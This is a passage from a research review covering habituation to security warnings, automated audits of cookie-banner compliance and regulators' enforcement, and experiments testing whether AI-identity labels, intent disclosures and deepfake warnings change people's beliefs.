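Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the decline in attention for longer. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Participants saw 40 security warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were *polymorphic*, meaning their appearance changed, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or growing. Participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.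 Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, which was slower for the polymorphic warnings.

The researchers also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones, because seeing 160 warnings a day inside a scanner is unlike normal life. They asked 102 students to install and rate three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and made them pass a quiz on these rules.

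| Warning design | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

Changing the warning's appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline. Students may have stopped rejecting risky apps because they learned that nothing bad happened when they installed one, but this was equally true for both groups, so it cannot explain why rejections fell by 32 percentage points in one group and only 11 in the other. However, the study lasted only three weeks, while people have seen cookie banners for years, and a changing design might eventually become familiar too.

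How fast people habituate to warnings depends on what researchers measure. The brain's response drops at the second exposure, while the students' behaviour changed gradually over an average of about 70 warnings each. A person can therefore look less closely at a warning and still obey it for some time.

### Whether the decline spreads to other notices

People who learn to dismiss one kind of message may start dismissing others. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) notes earlier cases in which people's response to a warning on one website carried over to another. AI transparency notices could be affected in this way, since people will see them after years of closing cookie banners.

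*The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment with 600 Americans recruited online. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs under time pressure. After each picture, they had to click "continue" to dismiss a small box reporting their score. For half of the participants, a security warning replaced the score box after the first picture. The other half saw the warning after the fifteenth picture, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes. People's response time to the score box levelled off after about four exposures.

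Two of the warnings looked much like the score box. One asked for access to the participant's location, and about 25% allowed it when it came first, compared with about 46% when it came after the score boxes. The other asked to install a browser extension, and the share who allowed it rose from about 25% to 39%, although the evidence for this increase is weaker. Two messages that looked quite different, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, showed no significant change.

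Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning reacted no faster after 14 score boxes than at the start. The warnings differed in content as well as appearance, which is a more serious problem. Only about 3% of participants saved the unknown program, whether that warning came first or fifteenth. The others may have declined because the message looked unfamiliar or because saving an unknown program sounded dangerous.

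A later article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study. It confirms that habituation to routine notifications can spread to security warnings people have never seen before. This can happen even when people can tell the two apart if they think about it. Making the warning look different from the notifications reduced the effect, and so did requiring a different action to respond to it.

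These results make it likely that an AI notice designed like a cookie banner would lose some attention from the start. They don't support the claim that people have learned from banners to ignore every online notice, because the effect in the Batman experiment depended on resemblance.

### Warnings that keep working

Habituation weakens warnings without making them useless. After three weeks of identical warnings, the students in the app-store experiment still rejected more than half of the risky apps. Those warnings had the advantage of naming a specific danger and appearing just before a decision, and the students had also been told that they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

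Research on web browsers also suggests that asking for a decision helps. *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) summarises earlier studies in which people tended to ignore passive signs, such as the padlock that marks an encrypted connection, but responded better to warnings that interrupted them and required an action. Responses also varied with the website's reputation, which suggests that people were using some judgement. The paper advises against showing warnings when there is no danger, because people who see too many come to underestimate the risk.

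Cookie banners interrupt people and ask for a decision, but they have few of the other advantages. They appear on both harmless and intrusive websites, and visitors rarely see any consequence of accepting or refusing. An AI-identity notice is more like the padlock because it asks for no decision.

### Which claims about cookie fatigue rest on measurements

Research papers often treat cookie fatigue as an established fact. In *The Privacy Placebo*, Guo and Wei (2026) call consent a series of "rituals" and cite earlier work to argue that people generally accept out of habit or resignation. They themselves measured how much scrolling, waiting and searching 500 websites require before a visitor can refuse, which they say does not capture comprehension. In *Don't accept all and continue*, Gerber, Stöver and colleagues also start from the premise that people answer banners in a "habituated" way,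 and then test ways to interrupt the habit with 167 participants.

Part of the confusion comes from treating habit and habituation as the same thing. A habit is an action people perform automatically, while habituation is a loss of attention. Someone can click "accept" out of habit while knowing exactly what the banner says. Bielova and colleagues' French experiment found evidence of habit, but it didn't show how closely anyone looked at the banner. Measuring that would require tracking the same people's attention to cookie banners over several weeks, much as Vance and colleagues tracked attention to security warnings over five days.

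| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Cookie banners annoy most people | Measured: 76% in Bitkom's 2024 survey, though under half in 2020 |
| Three quarters of people do not understand banners | Nothing: this is a misquotation of the same survey |
| Many people misunderstand what closing a banner does | Measured, in the United States |
| Plainer wording improves understanding of banners | Readability formulas only; Bećirović and colleagues tested no readers |
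| People accept cookies out of habit | Measured in part, through people's own explanations and the effect of earlier banners |
| People pay less attention to banners the more they see | Inferred from experiments on security warnings |
| Banners make people ignore other kinds of notice | Asserted; experiments show a spread between similar-looking messages, but did not use cookie banners |

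## Did websites obey the cookie rules, and did fines change their behaviour?

A neutral cookie banner protects people only if websites use one and respect their choices. A website may leave out the "reject" button, or include one that does nothing. Researchers check for both failures with programs that visit thousands of websites and record what each one does.

### How an automated audit works

The first three steps below follow *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025), and the fourth and fifth follow *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025).

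1. Load the page in a clean browser with no stored cookies. Some websites delay their banner or wait for signs of a human visitor, so the program pauses for ten seconds and simulates mouse movements.
2. Find the banner. The program looks for anything that stays fixed on top of the page and contains one of 363 phrases common in cookie banners, in all the official languages of the countries studied.
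3. Classify the buttons. It compares the text of each button with 4,081 labels that the researchers had already sorted into "accept", "reject", "settings", "save" and "pay".
4. Refuse. The program opens the cookie settings and switches off every category it can.
5. Compare the cookies. It reloads the page, visits a few other pages on the same website, and checks the cookies that the browser sends against the ones it has just refused.
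6. Check a sample by hand. Nouwens and colleagues compared their program's results with 3,100 screenshots, 100 from each country.

An audit of banner design can skip the fourth and fifth steps, which makes it much easier to run on a large scale.

Every step can go wrong, and the program may miss the banner entirely. For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues replayed old copies of web pages from two internet archives. They checked 500 websites by hand and found that their method had caught only 53% of the banners.

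The program may also misread the buttons. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) describes BannerClick, a program that clicked the wrong button on 13 websites because their labels contained phrases such as "NOT Accept". Refusing is harder to automate than accepting, because the option to refuse is often inside the settings. BannerClick refused cookies on 377 of 524 websites. Another 81 had no way to refuse, and it failed on the remaining 66. An auditor who assumed that every failure meant there was no way to refuse would have reported 147 such websites instead of 81.

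Comparing cookies causes different problems. A website needs to remember that a visitor has refused, and it usually uses a cookie to do this. A program that treats any cookie after a refusal as a violation would wrongly count that one. Other cookies appear only on some pages, such as those with an embedded YouTube video. Tang and colleagues think this is why they could reproduce only about nine in ten of their program's findings by hand.

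### Do banners offer a fair choice?

For their 2020 paper, Nouwens and colleagues scanned the UK's 10,000 most visited websites in September 2019 for banners from five leading consent management platforms, and collected data from 680 sites. They checked these sites against three minimum conditions: consent had to require a clear action such as a click, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional boxes could start out ticked. Only 11.8% of the 680 met all three.

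The failures were obvious. About a third of the websites treated something other than a click on the banner as consent, and 17% treated just visiting the site as consent. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere. The websites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315, and reading an average website's descriptions of them would have taken about half an hour.

In a far larger 2025 study, Nouwens and colleagues collected data from 254,148 websites in 31 countries in August and September 2024, aiming for the 10,000 most popular in each country. They found banners on 67% of the sites. Only 15% of the banners (25,789 of 169,901) met their minimum conditions: an "accept" and a "reject" button on the first page that stood out about equally, no pre-ticked boxes, and a way to consent to some purposes and not others. The most common fault was a missing "reject" button, on 56% of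 banners.

The 15% result came from a stricter test than the 11.8% result five years earlier. The later test also covered how visible the buttons were and whether people could choose between purposes, so the small difference between the two figures doesn't show that almost nothing improved. There was a large change in how easily people could refuse cookies. In 2019, about 13% of the websites let people refuse as easily as they could accept, while in 2024, 45% of the banners had a "reject" button on the first page. This comparison is only approximate because the samples differ.

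Dimova and colleagues avoided the problem by following the same 2,479 European websites, whose archived copies showed a banner throughout the period from September 2018 to September 2024. The share with both an "accept" and a "reject" option rose from 3% to 31%. Both figures may be too high because the program overlooks about a third of the banners that lack a "reject" button. The increase is more trustworthy than either figure because the same program produced both.

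### Does refusing work?

Tang and colleagues used a program called ConsentChk to test whether websites respect a refusal. They started with 1,793 popular English-language websites whose banners came from OneTrust, CookiePro or Cookiebot, and could analyse 1,312. In October 2024 they visited each one through internet addresses in eight places. The program found at least one problem on 96% of the websites when visiting from Ireland, and on 98% from Michigan, which has no general privacy law.

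In tests run from Ireland, ConsentChk found that 86% of the websites used a cookie that the program had refused, and 90% used a cookie that visitors could not refuse because the banner's list left it out. About 3% put the same cookie in two categories, only one of which visitors could refuse. Tang and colleagues point out that these problems do not necessarily break the law, because some places allow tracking without consent.

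Many of the failures look like carelessness. A CMP's software often can't block a tracking script unless the website's developers have labelled the script with the right category and loaded the CMP's code before everything else. If they forget either step, the script runs whatever the visitor clicks. On Scientific American's website, the researchers refused "performance" cookies, but Google Analytics cookies still loaded. Website owners who benefit from such a mistake have little reason to look for it, and visitors have almost no way to notice it.

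Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, report a much lower figure. They used their program, UMBRA, to try to visit 14,000 websites between January and October 2025, and found 1,960 banners, only 84 of them in the American sample.

| Problem | EU websites (838 banners) | US websites (84 banners) | Most popular worldwide (1,038 banners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies set despite a refusal | 23% | 25% | 24% |
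| Cookies set before the visitor answers | 44% | 83% | 68% |
| No way to withdraw consent later | 42% | 54% | 40% |
| Refusing takes more clicks than accepting | 61% | 63% | 57% |

Some of UMBRA's other results are hard to believe. It found no banners that hid the "reject" option on a second page, yet it found that refusing took more clicks than accepting on most banners. It also found no banners that highlighted "accept", yet the paper associates that design with two CMPs. The zeros probably reflect a fault in the program, and the published accuracy scores don't rule this out because they cover only newer kinds of dark pattern. The figures on refusal come from a different part of the program, which the researchers checked against a simpler program that only collects cookies.

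ConsentChk starts each visit with a clean browser, which few real visitors have. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) used a more realistic method. Its program went through the 20,000 most popular websites, accepting cookies on the first half and refusing them on the second, and counted the tracking cookies on the second half. Advertising companies operate on many websites, so a person who accepts a company's cookie on a news site can carry it to a shop that works with the same company, and refusing cookies at the shop may not remove it.

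### Why the percentages differ

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy laws, found that estimates of the share of banners that don't comply with the GDPR ranged from 54% to 95%. Estimates from the newer audits vary just as widely.

| Audit | Sample | What counts as a failure | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 680 UK websites using five CMPs | Consent without a click, harder to refuse than accept, or pre-ticked boxes | 88% |
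| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 169,901 banners in 31 countries | No equally visible "reject" button, pre-ticked boxes, or no choice between purposes | 85% |
| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 European websites that always had a banner | No "reject" option found (2024) | 69% |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,312 English-language websites using three brands of banner, visited from Ireland | At least one refused, unlisted or contradictory cookie | 96% |
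| Singh and colleagues | 838 banners on EU websites | Cookies set despite a refusal | 23% |

The main reason is that the audits test different things, and the choice of test can greatly change a country's result. In Denmark, 72% of the banners in Nouwens and colleagues' 2025 study had a "reject" button on the first page, the highest share of any country. But Denmark ranked only about twelfth on the whole test, which 17% of its banners passed, partly because many gave the "reject" button less prominence or offered no choice between purposes.

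Audits also disagree when they seem to measure the same thing. Tang and colleagues found that 86% of websites ignored a refusal, but they cite a 2022 audit by Bollinger and colleagues that found 21%. One cause may be the number of visits, because Tang and colleagues combined the results of ten. If a website sets a forbidden cookie on one visit in five, an audit has a 20% chance of catching it in a single visit and an 89% chance in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Visiting more pages also raises the chance of catching a violation. The higher figure is still valid, since people return to websites too, but it measures the share of websites that ignore a refusal at least once, not the share of refusals that are ignored.

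The law differs slightly between countries. According to Nouwens and colleagues, France's regulator treats closing a banner as a refusal and Sweden's does not, while Denmark's considers a green "accept" button an unlawful nudge. Dimova and colleagues add that regulators disagree on whether "accept" and "reject" must appear on the same page, and that Italy's guidance discourages treating the two equally. A single test for 31 countries will therefore fail some websites that followed their own regulator's advice.

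Even a perfect audit of banners would miss websites that have no banner. Some of these sites don't track people and don't need one, but others track people without asking, which is worse than asking through a flawed banner.

### Who enforced the rules?

National data protection authorities enforce most of the cookie rules, and some have been far more active than others. Dimova and colleagues searched a case database run by noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, and found 287 relevant cases that mentioned cookies among more than 2,000. The table adds results from both large studies for a selection of countries. The first compliance column shows how many of the websites Dimova and colleagues studied had a "reject" option, and the second shows how many banners passed Nouwens and colleagues' full test.

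| Country | Cookie cases | Total fines | "Reject" option, September 2024 | Passed full test, August to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None recorded | 61% | 17% |
| Austria | 19 | None recorded | 44% | 21% |
| Spain | 74 | €37 million | 43% | 28% |
| Slovakia | None recorded | None recorded | 43% | 25% |
| France | 43 | €645 million | 42% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 14 | €1.2 million | 26% | 9% |
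| Slovenia | None recorded | None recorded | 18% | 3% |
| Bulgaria | None recorded | None recorded | 14% | 4% |

In the best-known case, the French regulator CNIL fined Google and Facebook on 31 December 2021 because their banners let people accept cookies in one click but had no "reject" button on the same page. Singh and colleagues put the fines at about $170 million for Google and $68 million for Facebook. In April 2022, Google announced a new banner, which it introduced across the EU. The CNIL has continued to issue large fines. In September 2025, it fined Google 325 million euros, partly over the cookies it set when people created an account, and the online clothing retailer Shein 150 million euros.

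Spain brought more cases than any other country, with much smaller fines. Even there, any one website was unlikely to face a case. Nouwens and colleagues found 4,975 failing banners among popular Spanish websites in 2024. Even if each of Spain's 74 cases had involved a different one of these banners, regulators would have acted on only about 1.5% of them.

Campaigners and regulators have tried to reach more websites by contacting them in bulk. In May 2021, noyb sent complaints to the owners of some 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners, before going to the authorities. By August, the owners had fixed 42% of the problems. In January 2025, the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced that it would check the country's 1,000 most popular websites. It had already checked the first 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them.

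### Did guidance and fines change anything?

In a 2025 study, Nouwens and colleagues found little sign that guidance or fines had changed websites' behaviour. They compared countries whose regulators had published guidance on cookies, or had issued fines, with countries whose regulators had not. The pass rate was 2.8 percentage points higher where regulators had published guidance, and guidance explained 0.8% of the variation between websites. Fines made no measurable difference.

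These results are weaker evidence against enforcement than they appear. Pass rates ranged from 3% in Slovenia to 28% in Spain, but websites within each country also varied widely. The study's totals imply that all differences between countries account for only about 3% of the variation between banners. Even if national guidance and fines had worked very well, they could not have explained much more than that, so the 0.8% they did explain is small but not trivial.

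Comparing countries also misses effects that cross borders. When Google responded to a French fine by changing its banner throughout the EU, it raised compliance as much in countries that had fined nobody as in France. Nouwens and colleagues warn that records of fines are incomplete, that a fine's size and age probably matter, and that their result does not prove fines ineffective.

Dimova and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from a similar comparison. Across 23 countries, websites were more likely to have a "reject" option where regulators had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) or had published guidance (0.62). These correlations don't show that the cases or guidance caused websites to add the option, because a country that cares about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful website owners. The two studies also classify some countries differently,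 and only one counts Portugal and Sweden as having guidance.

The timing of changes is more informative. In France, Dimova and colleagues saw no jump when the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in January 2020, or when its grace period ended in March 2021, but they did see one after the decisions to fine Google and Facebook. By March 2022, 16% more French websites had a "reject" option, and another 22% had added one by September. The base for these percentages is unclear, and only 81 of the French websites had a banner throughout the study, so the dates are more reliable than the amounts. Even so, websites that had ignored two years of advice seem to have reacted within months of the fines against other companies.

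The two periods of rapid change across all 30 countries in the study were 2022 and December 2023 to September 2024. The second has no obvious cause. Dimova and colleagues suggest new European guidelines, more enforcement or greater awareness of privacy, but it is easy to find explanations after the event. The French jump could also be partly a coincidence, since noyb's complaints were still under way.

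*ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) followed 2,400 websites every month for nine months. After enforcement, the share with a visible "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points. The researchers found no trends that had begun before enforcement, which makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Nine months is too short to tell whether the improvements lasted.

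Singh and colleagues go further and credit large fines with eliminating banners that only let people accept. Their evidence is that UMBRA recorded no such banners, but this is one of its doubtful zero results. Only months earlier, Nouwens and colleagues had found that more than half of European banners lacked a "reject" button on the first page.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns buttons, which regulators can check by looking at a page. There is much less evidence that enforcement made the buttons work. Tang and colleagues suggest that violations have become slightly more common, rising from 92% of websites in a 2019 audit to 95% in 2022 and 96% in their own. But the audits used different samples and definitions, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence of a trend.

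The best sign that the law affects tracking itself is that the same websites set different numbers of third-party cookies, which come from other companies such as advertisers, depending on the visitor's location. They set an average of about 9 when ConsentChk visited from Ireland and about 29 when it visited from Michigan. The UK, which has similar rules to the EU, had almost the same number as Ireland. This suggests that the law explains the difference, though advertisers may also be keener to track Americans. The threat of enforcement seems to have reduced tracking considerably, even though most websites still do some of it after a visitor refuses.

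### Are banner suppliers responsible?

In Nouwens and colleagues' 2025 study, at least 67% of banners came from consent management platforms (CMPs) rather than from the websites themselves. Three companies (Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust) supplied more than a third of those. Compliance varied far more between suppliers than between countries.

| Supplier | Banners found | Passed the full test |
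|---|---|---|
| Shopify | 1,431 | 65% |
| OneTrust | 9,101 | 41% |
| Usercentrics | 19,549 | 17% |
| CookieYes | 14,102 | 8% |
| Osano | 8,037 | 4% |

The supplier explained 18% of the variation in compliance, over twenty times as much as guidance did. The 18% is probably somewhat too high, because the statistics published with it imply that the calculation covered all 270,369 websites the researchers tried to visit, including about 100,000 that had no banner or did not load. If the calculation treated those as failures, using a CMP appears more beneficial than it is, partly because a website with a CMP has a banner to assess. This doesn't affect the differences between suppliers in the table, which compare banners with other banners.

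Dimova and colleagues question how much influence CMPs have. They concluded that website owners made most of the improvements themselves, after hearing about fines or receiving a complaint. If CMPs had responded to the French fines by improving their products, websites using them should have improved faster than websites with homemade banners, but both groups improved at about the same time. They also found no support for the idea that CMPs gave new customers better banners than old ones. No major CMP ever switched all its customers to a compliant design.

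Even the OneTrust campaign fits this account. The share of OneTrust banners with a "reject" option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, but noyb had written to the websites and not to OneTrust. (The French decisions fell in the same period, so the campaign may not deserve all the credit.)

The two findings are compatible because one concerns differences between websites and the other concerns changes over time. A supplier's standard settings could keep thousands of websites at a low level of compliance for years without ever causing an improvement. Careful companies may also choose careful suppliers, in which case a good score reflects the customers as much as the product. Shopify is an exception because its banner comes with a service for running online shops, and few merchants can have chosen that service for its cookie banner. Their high pass rate suggests that a good default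 makes a difference when customers have little reason to change it.

Suppliers have not always offered good defaults. *SoK* reports that many CMPs' standard banners highlighted "accept", and that 38% of CMPs offered no design that avoided steering people. Tang and colleagues found that suppliers also let customers test which layout gets the most people to accept, and offer ready-made settings only for the best-known privacy laws. These services appeal to website owners, who pay for the banners, rather than to visitors.

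Regulators have mostly pursued website owners. Nouwens and colleagues argue that they should target CMPs too, and there is some support for this in both the law and the data. The Court of Justice has held that IAB Europe, the advertising trade body whose technical standard many CMPs follow, shares responsibility for the data processing that its standard helps to shape. If the banners from just two CMPs, Usercentrics and CookieYes, had passed as often as OneTrust's, the overall pass rate across the 31 countries would have been about 21% instead of 15%. Regulators would have had to persuade two companies instead of more than 9,000 website owners, although some owners would no doubt have changed the settings back.

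## Do AI transparency notices change what people believe or do?

A company can show an AI transparency notice exactly as the law requires without making its customers any better at protecting themselves. Researchers test the effect of a notice by giving groups of people the same chatbot, article or video, some with a notice and some without, and comparing their reactions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest test of the EU's rule on chatbots, run in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply.

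### One persuasive chatbot, with three levels of disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 UK adults to each give their opinion of one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and gave their opinion again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

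Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice differed. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card plus an *intent disclosure*, a notice of what an AI system has been instructed to achieve. It stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and was supposed to hide this aim. It also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions.

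| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI-identity notice | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI-identity notice with intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI-identity notice made no meaningful difference, while the intent disclosure halved the chatbot's influence.

An ordinary significance test can't establish the first of these results, because it only checks whether a difference is too large to put down to chance, and a small study will often miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an *equivalence test*. Before collecting data, they chose a range of effects to treat as practically zero, from a reduction of 3.7 points to an increase of 3.7 points. They then tested whether the data ruled out effects outside that range, which amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside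 it. After adjustment for people's initial opinions, the estimated effect of the notice was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The notice may have weakened the chatbot's effect slightly, but probably by no more than 2 points, or about a sixth of that effect.

People saw and understood the notice but learned nothing new from it. Of those who had seen only the AI-identity notice, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But when asked whom they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one that had seen no notice, said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the no-notice group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label.

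The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, because they did not test the notice on people who thought they were talking to a human. A chatbot this recognisable might fall under the AI Act's exception for obvious cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about notices for a synthetic voice that most callers take for a person.

### Why disclosing intent made a difference

About 15% of participants who saw the intent disclosure explicitly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7% or 8% in the other groups. They also reported thinking of more counterarguments, found the conversation more manipulative and felt less warmly towards the chatbot, though they were not measurably angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr connect this to an older theory in marketing research that people resist persuasion when they recognise the attempt.

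Many participants already had some suspicion of the chatbot's aim. When asked whether it had been trying to influence them, their average answer across the three groups was slight agreement. The disclosure raised their awareness by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, a substantial but not dramatic increase. Knowing about the aim before the conversation may matter more than working it out during or after it.

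The size of the effect is uncertain. Compared with no notice, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 4.4 to 9.2 points, or about a third to almost three-quarters of the chatbot's influence. The effect appeared in both the more persuadable and less persuadable halves of the policies. The estimates for all 60 individual policies also pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence of consistency because, with about 25 participants per policy, the statistical model pulls each estimate strongly towards the overall average.

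The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which ones had an effect. One was that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, which sounds sinister. A campaign that disclosed its chatbot's aim would have little reason to give that instruction, so its disclosure might put people off less. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change of mind to avoid looking gullible after such a clear warning.

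Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one style of persuasion, on policies they had chosen because an earlier study had found people persuadable on them. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas a real user could read the disclosure and leave. The researchers add that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. This is a serious concern, because students in the app-store experiment heeded identical warnings much less after three weeks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw one card, once, for at least ten seconds, yet only 79% of those who saw the intent disclosure remembered it correctly.

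Making a chatbot less persuasive is not always desirable. An intent disclosure might make the same kind of chatbot less effective when a health agency uses it to correct a false rumour. The intent disclosure also damaged the campaign's reputation, as participants considered its methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. The AI-identity notice had neither effect.

### Labels do help people recognise AI content

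Whether a label works depends on what a study measures. A label can help people recognise AI-generated content without changing whether they believe it, whether they trust its publisher, or what they do next.

Labels are most successful at changing what people believe about who made the content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. When it had no label, 31% thought AI had written it, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. When the label credited an AI model, 94.6% believed AI was the author. The result for images seems similar. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, describe an earlier comparison of ten label designs, all of which led people to think AI had made or edited the content.

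Readers can know that AI was involved without understanding what it did. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people news articles that journalists and AI had produced together, with four ways of explaining who had done what. A short text was the least effective. Two timelines gave a clearer overview, but one made AI's share seem larger in articles that were mainly human work, and the other drew attention to the human part of articles that were mainly AI work.

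In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) measured the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they viewed 240 portraits, some photographed and some AI-made. Each portrait was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and some of the labels were false. Participants' eyes came to rest about 4% more often on AI-made faces when they had a label, but stayed about 5% less long each time, so total viewing time hardly changed. Labels caused almost no increase in how often their eyes came to rest on human faces.

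The researchers also recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). An early response associated with noticing something unexpected tended to be larger when there was a label. A later response, associated with reconsidering what one is looking at, tended to be larger when the label was false. Both differences were small, and their intervals include zero.

These results suggest that people take in a label and may look at the face again, but they are weak evidence that labels change how people see faces. The researchers counted the label as part of the image, so some of the extra pauses may just be people reading it. The paper also states that observers can't tell the AI-made faces from real ones, yet the researchers used a preliminary study of 169 people to select faces that most viewers thought looked artificial. A participant who saw "Made by a human" on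 one of these faces may have been reacting to an implausible claim. The researchers did not measure trust.

### Labelled text is slightly less believable but just as persuasive

Gallegos and colleagues had participants read a message arguing for one of four policies that few people have strong views on, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, an AI label changed that increase by 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The researchers also found no significant differences in how accurate participants thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

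This complicates the explanation for the chatbot result. The label was news to most of these readers, since fewer than a third would otherwise have thought that AI wrote the message, but it didn't make them more resistant to the message. Even new information therefore has to give people a reason to change their minds, and "AI wrote this" may not be one when the text consists of plausible facts and arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar finding for conversations from a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, in which a chatbot was about as persuasive whether people thought it was an AI or a human.

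The label described the author as an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, which is more flattering than anything the AI Act requires. This wording may have offset a negative reaction to AI authorship. Older participants, however, reacted about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to one crediting a human expert.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a plainer label on a better sample in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024, selecting them at random from postal addresses instead of relying on volunteers. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale,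 about 4% of the range. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy but had no significant effect on their support for it.

The two studies had different results for perceived accuracy, and the most likely cause is the wording of the label. Neither found that an AI label changed people's opinion of a policy. Wang and colleagues also found that the label reduced perceived accuracy less when they explained generative AI to people beforehand, the opposite of what they had predicted. More than half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If familiarity reduces the label's effect, the effect may be smaller now than in 2024.

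Earlier research often found a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label credited an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. First, people rated how persuasive the arguments were, and Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier evidence that such ratings often differ from how much an argument actually moves people. Second, comparing an AI label with a human label exaggerates the effect of the law, because most human writing on the internet has no label.

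An AI label doesn't protect people from misleading text. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI.

### Deepfakes influence people who know they are fake

A reader can reasonably ignore an AI label on an accurate argument, because the argument is equally accurate whoever wrote it. But a deepfake of a confession has no value as evidence once the viewer knows it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard such a video after a warning.

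In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the actor's face replaced. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Before the video, participants saw either no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". They then rated whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

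| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | Not tested | Not tested |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect, measured against the control group. That is a far better result than any AI label achieved on text, but 47% of people who saw the warning still thought the official was guilty because of what they had seen in the video of his fabricated confession, compared with 87% of those who saw no warning. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so these percentages are approximate.

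The videos also influenced some people who believed the warnings. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. A third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating a burger. Half of the viewers who had seen the warning and knew the video was fake still believed the confession.

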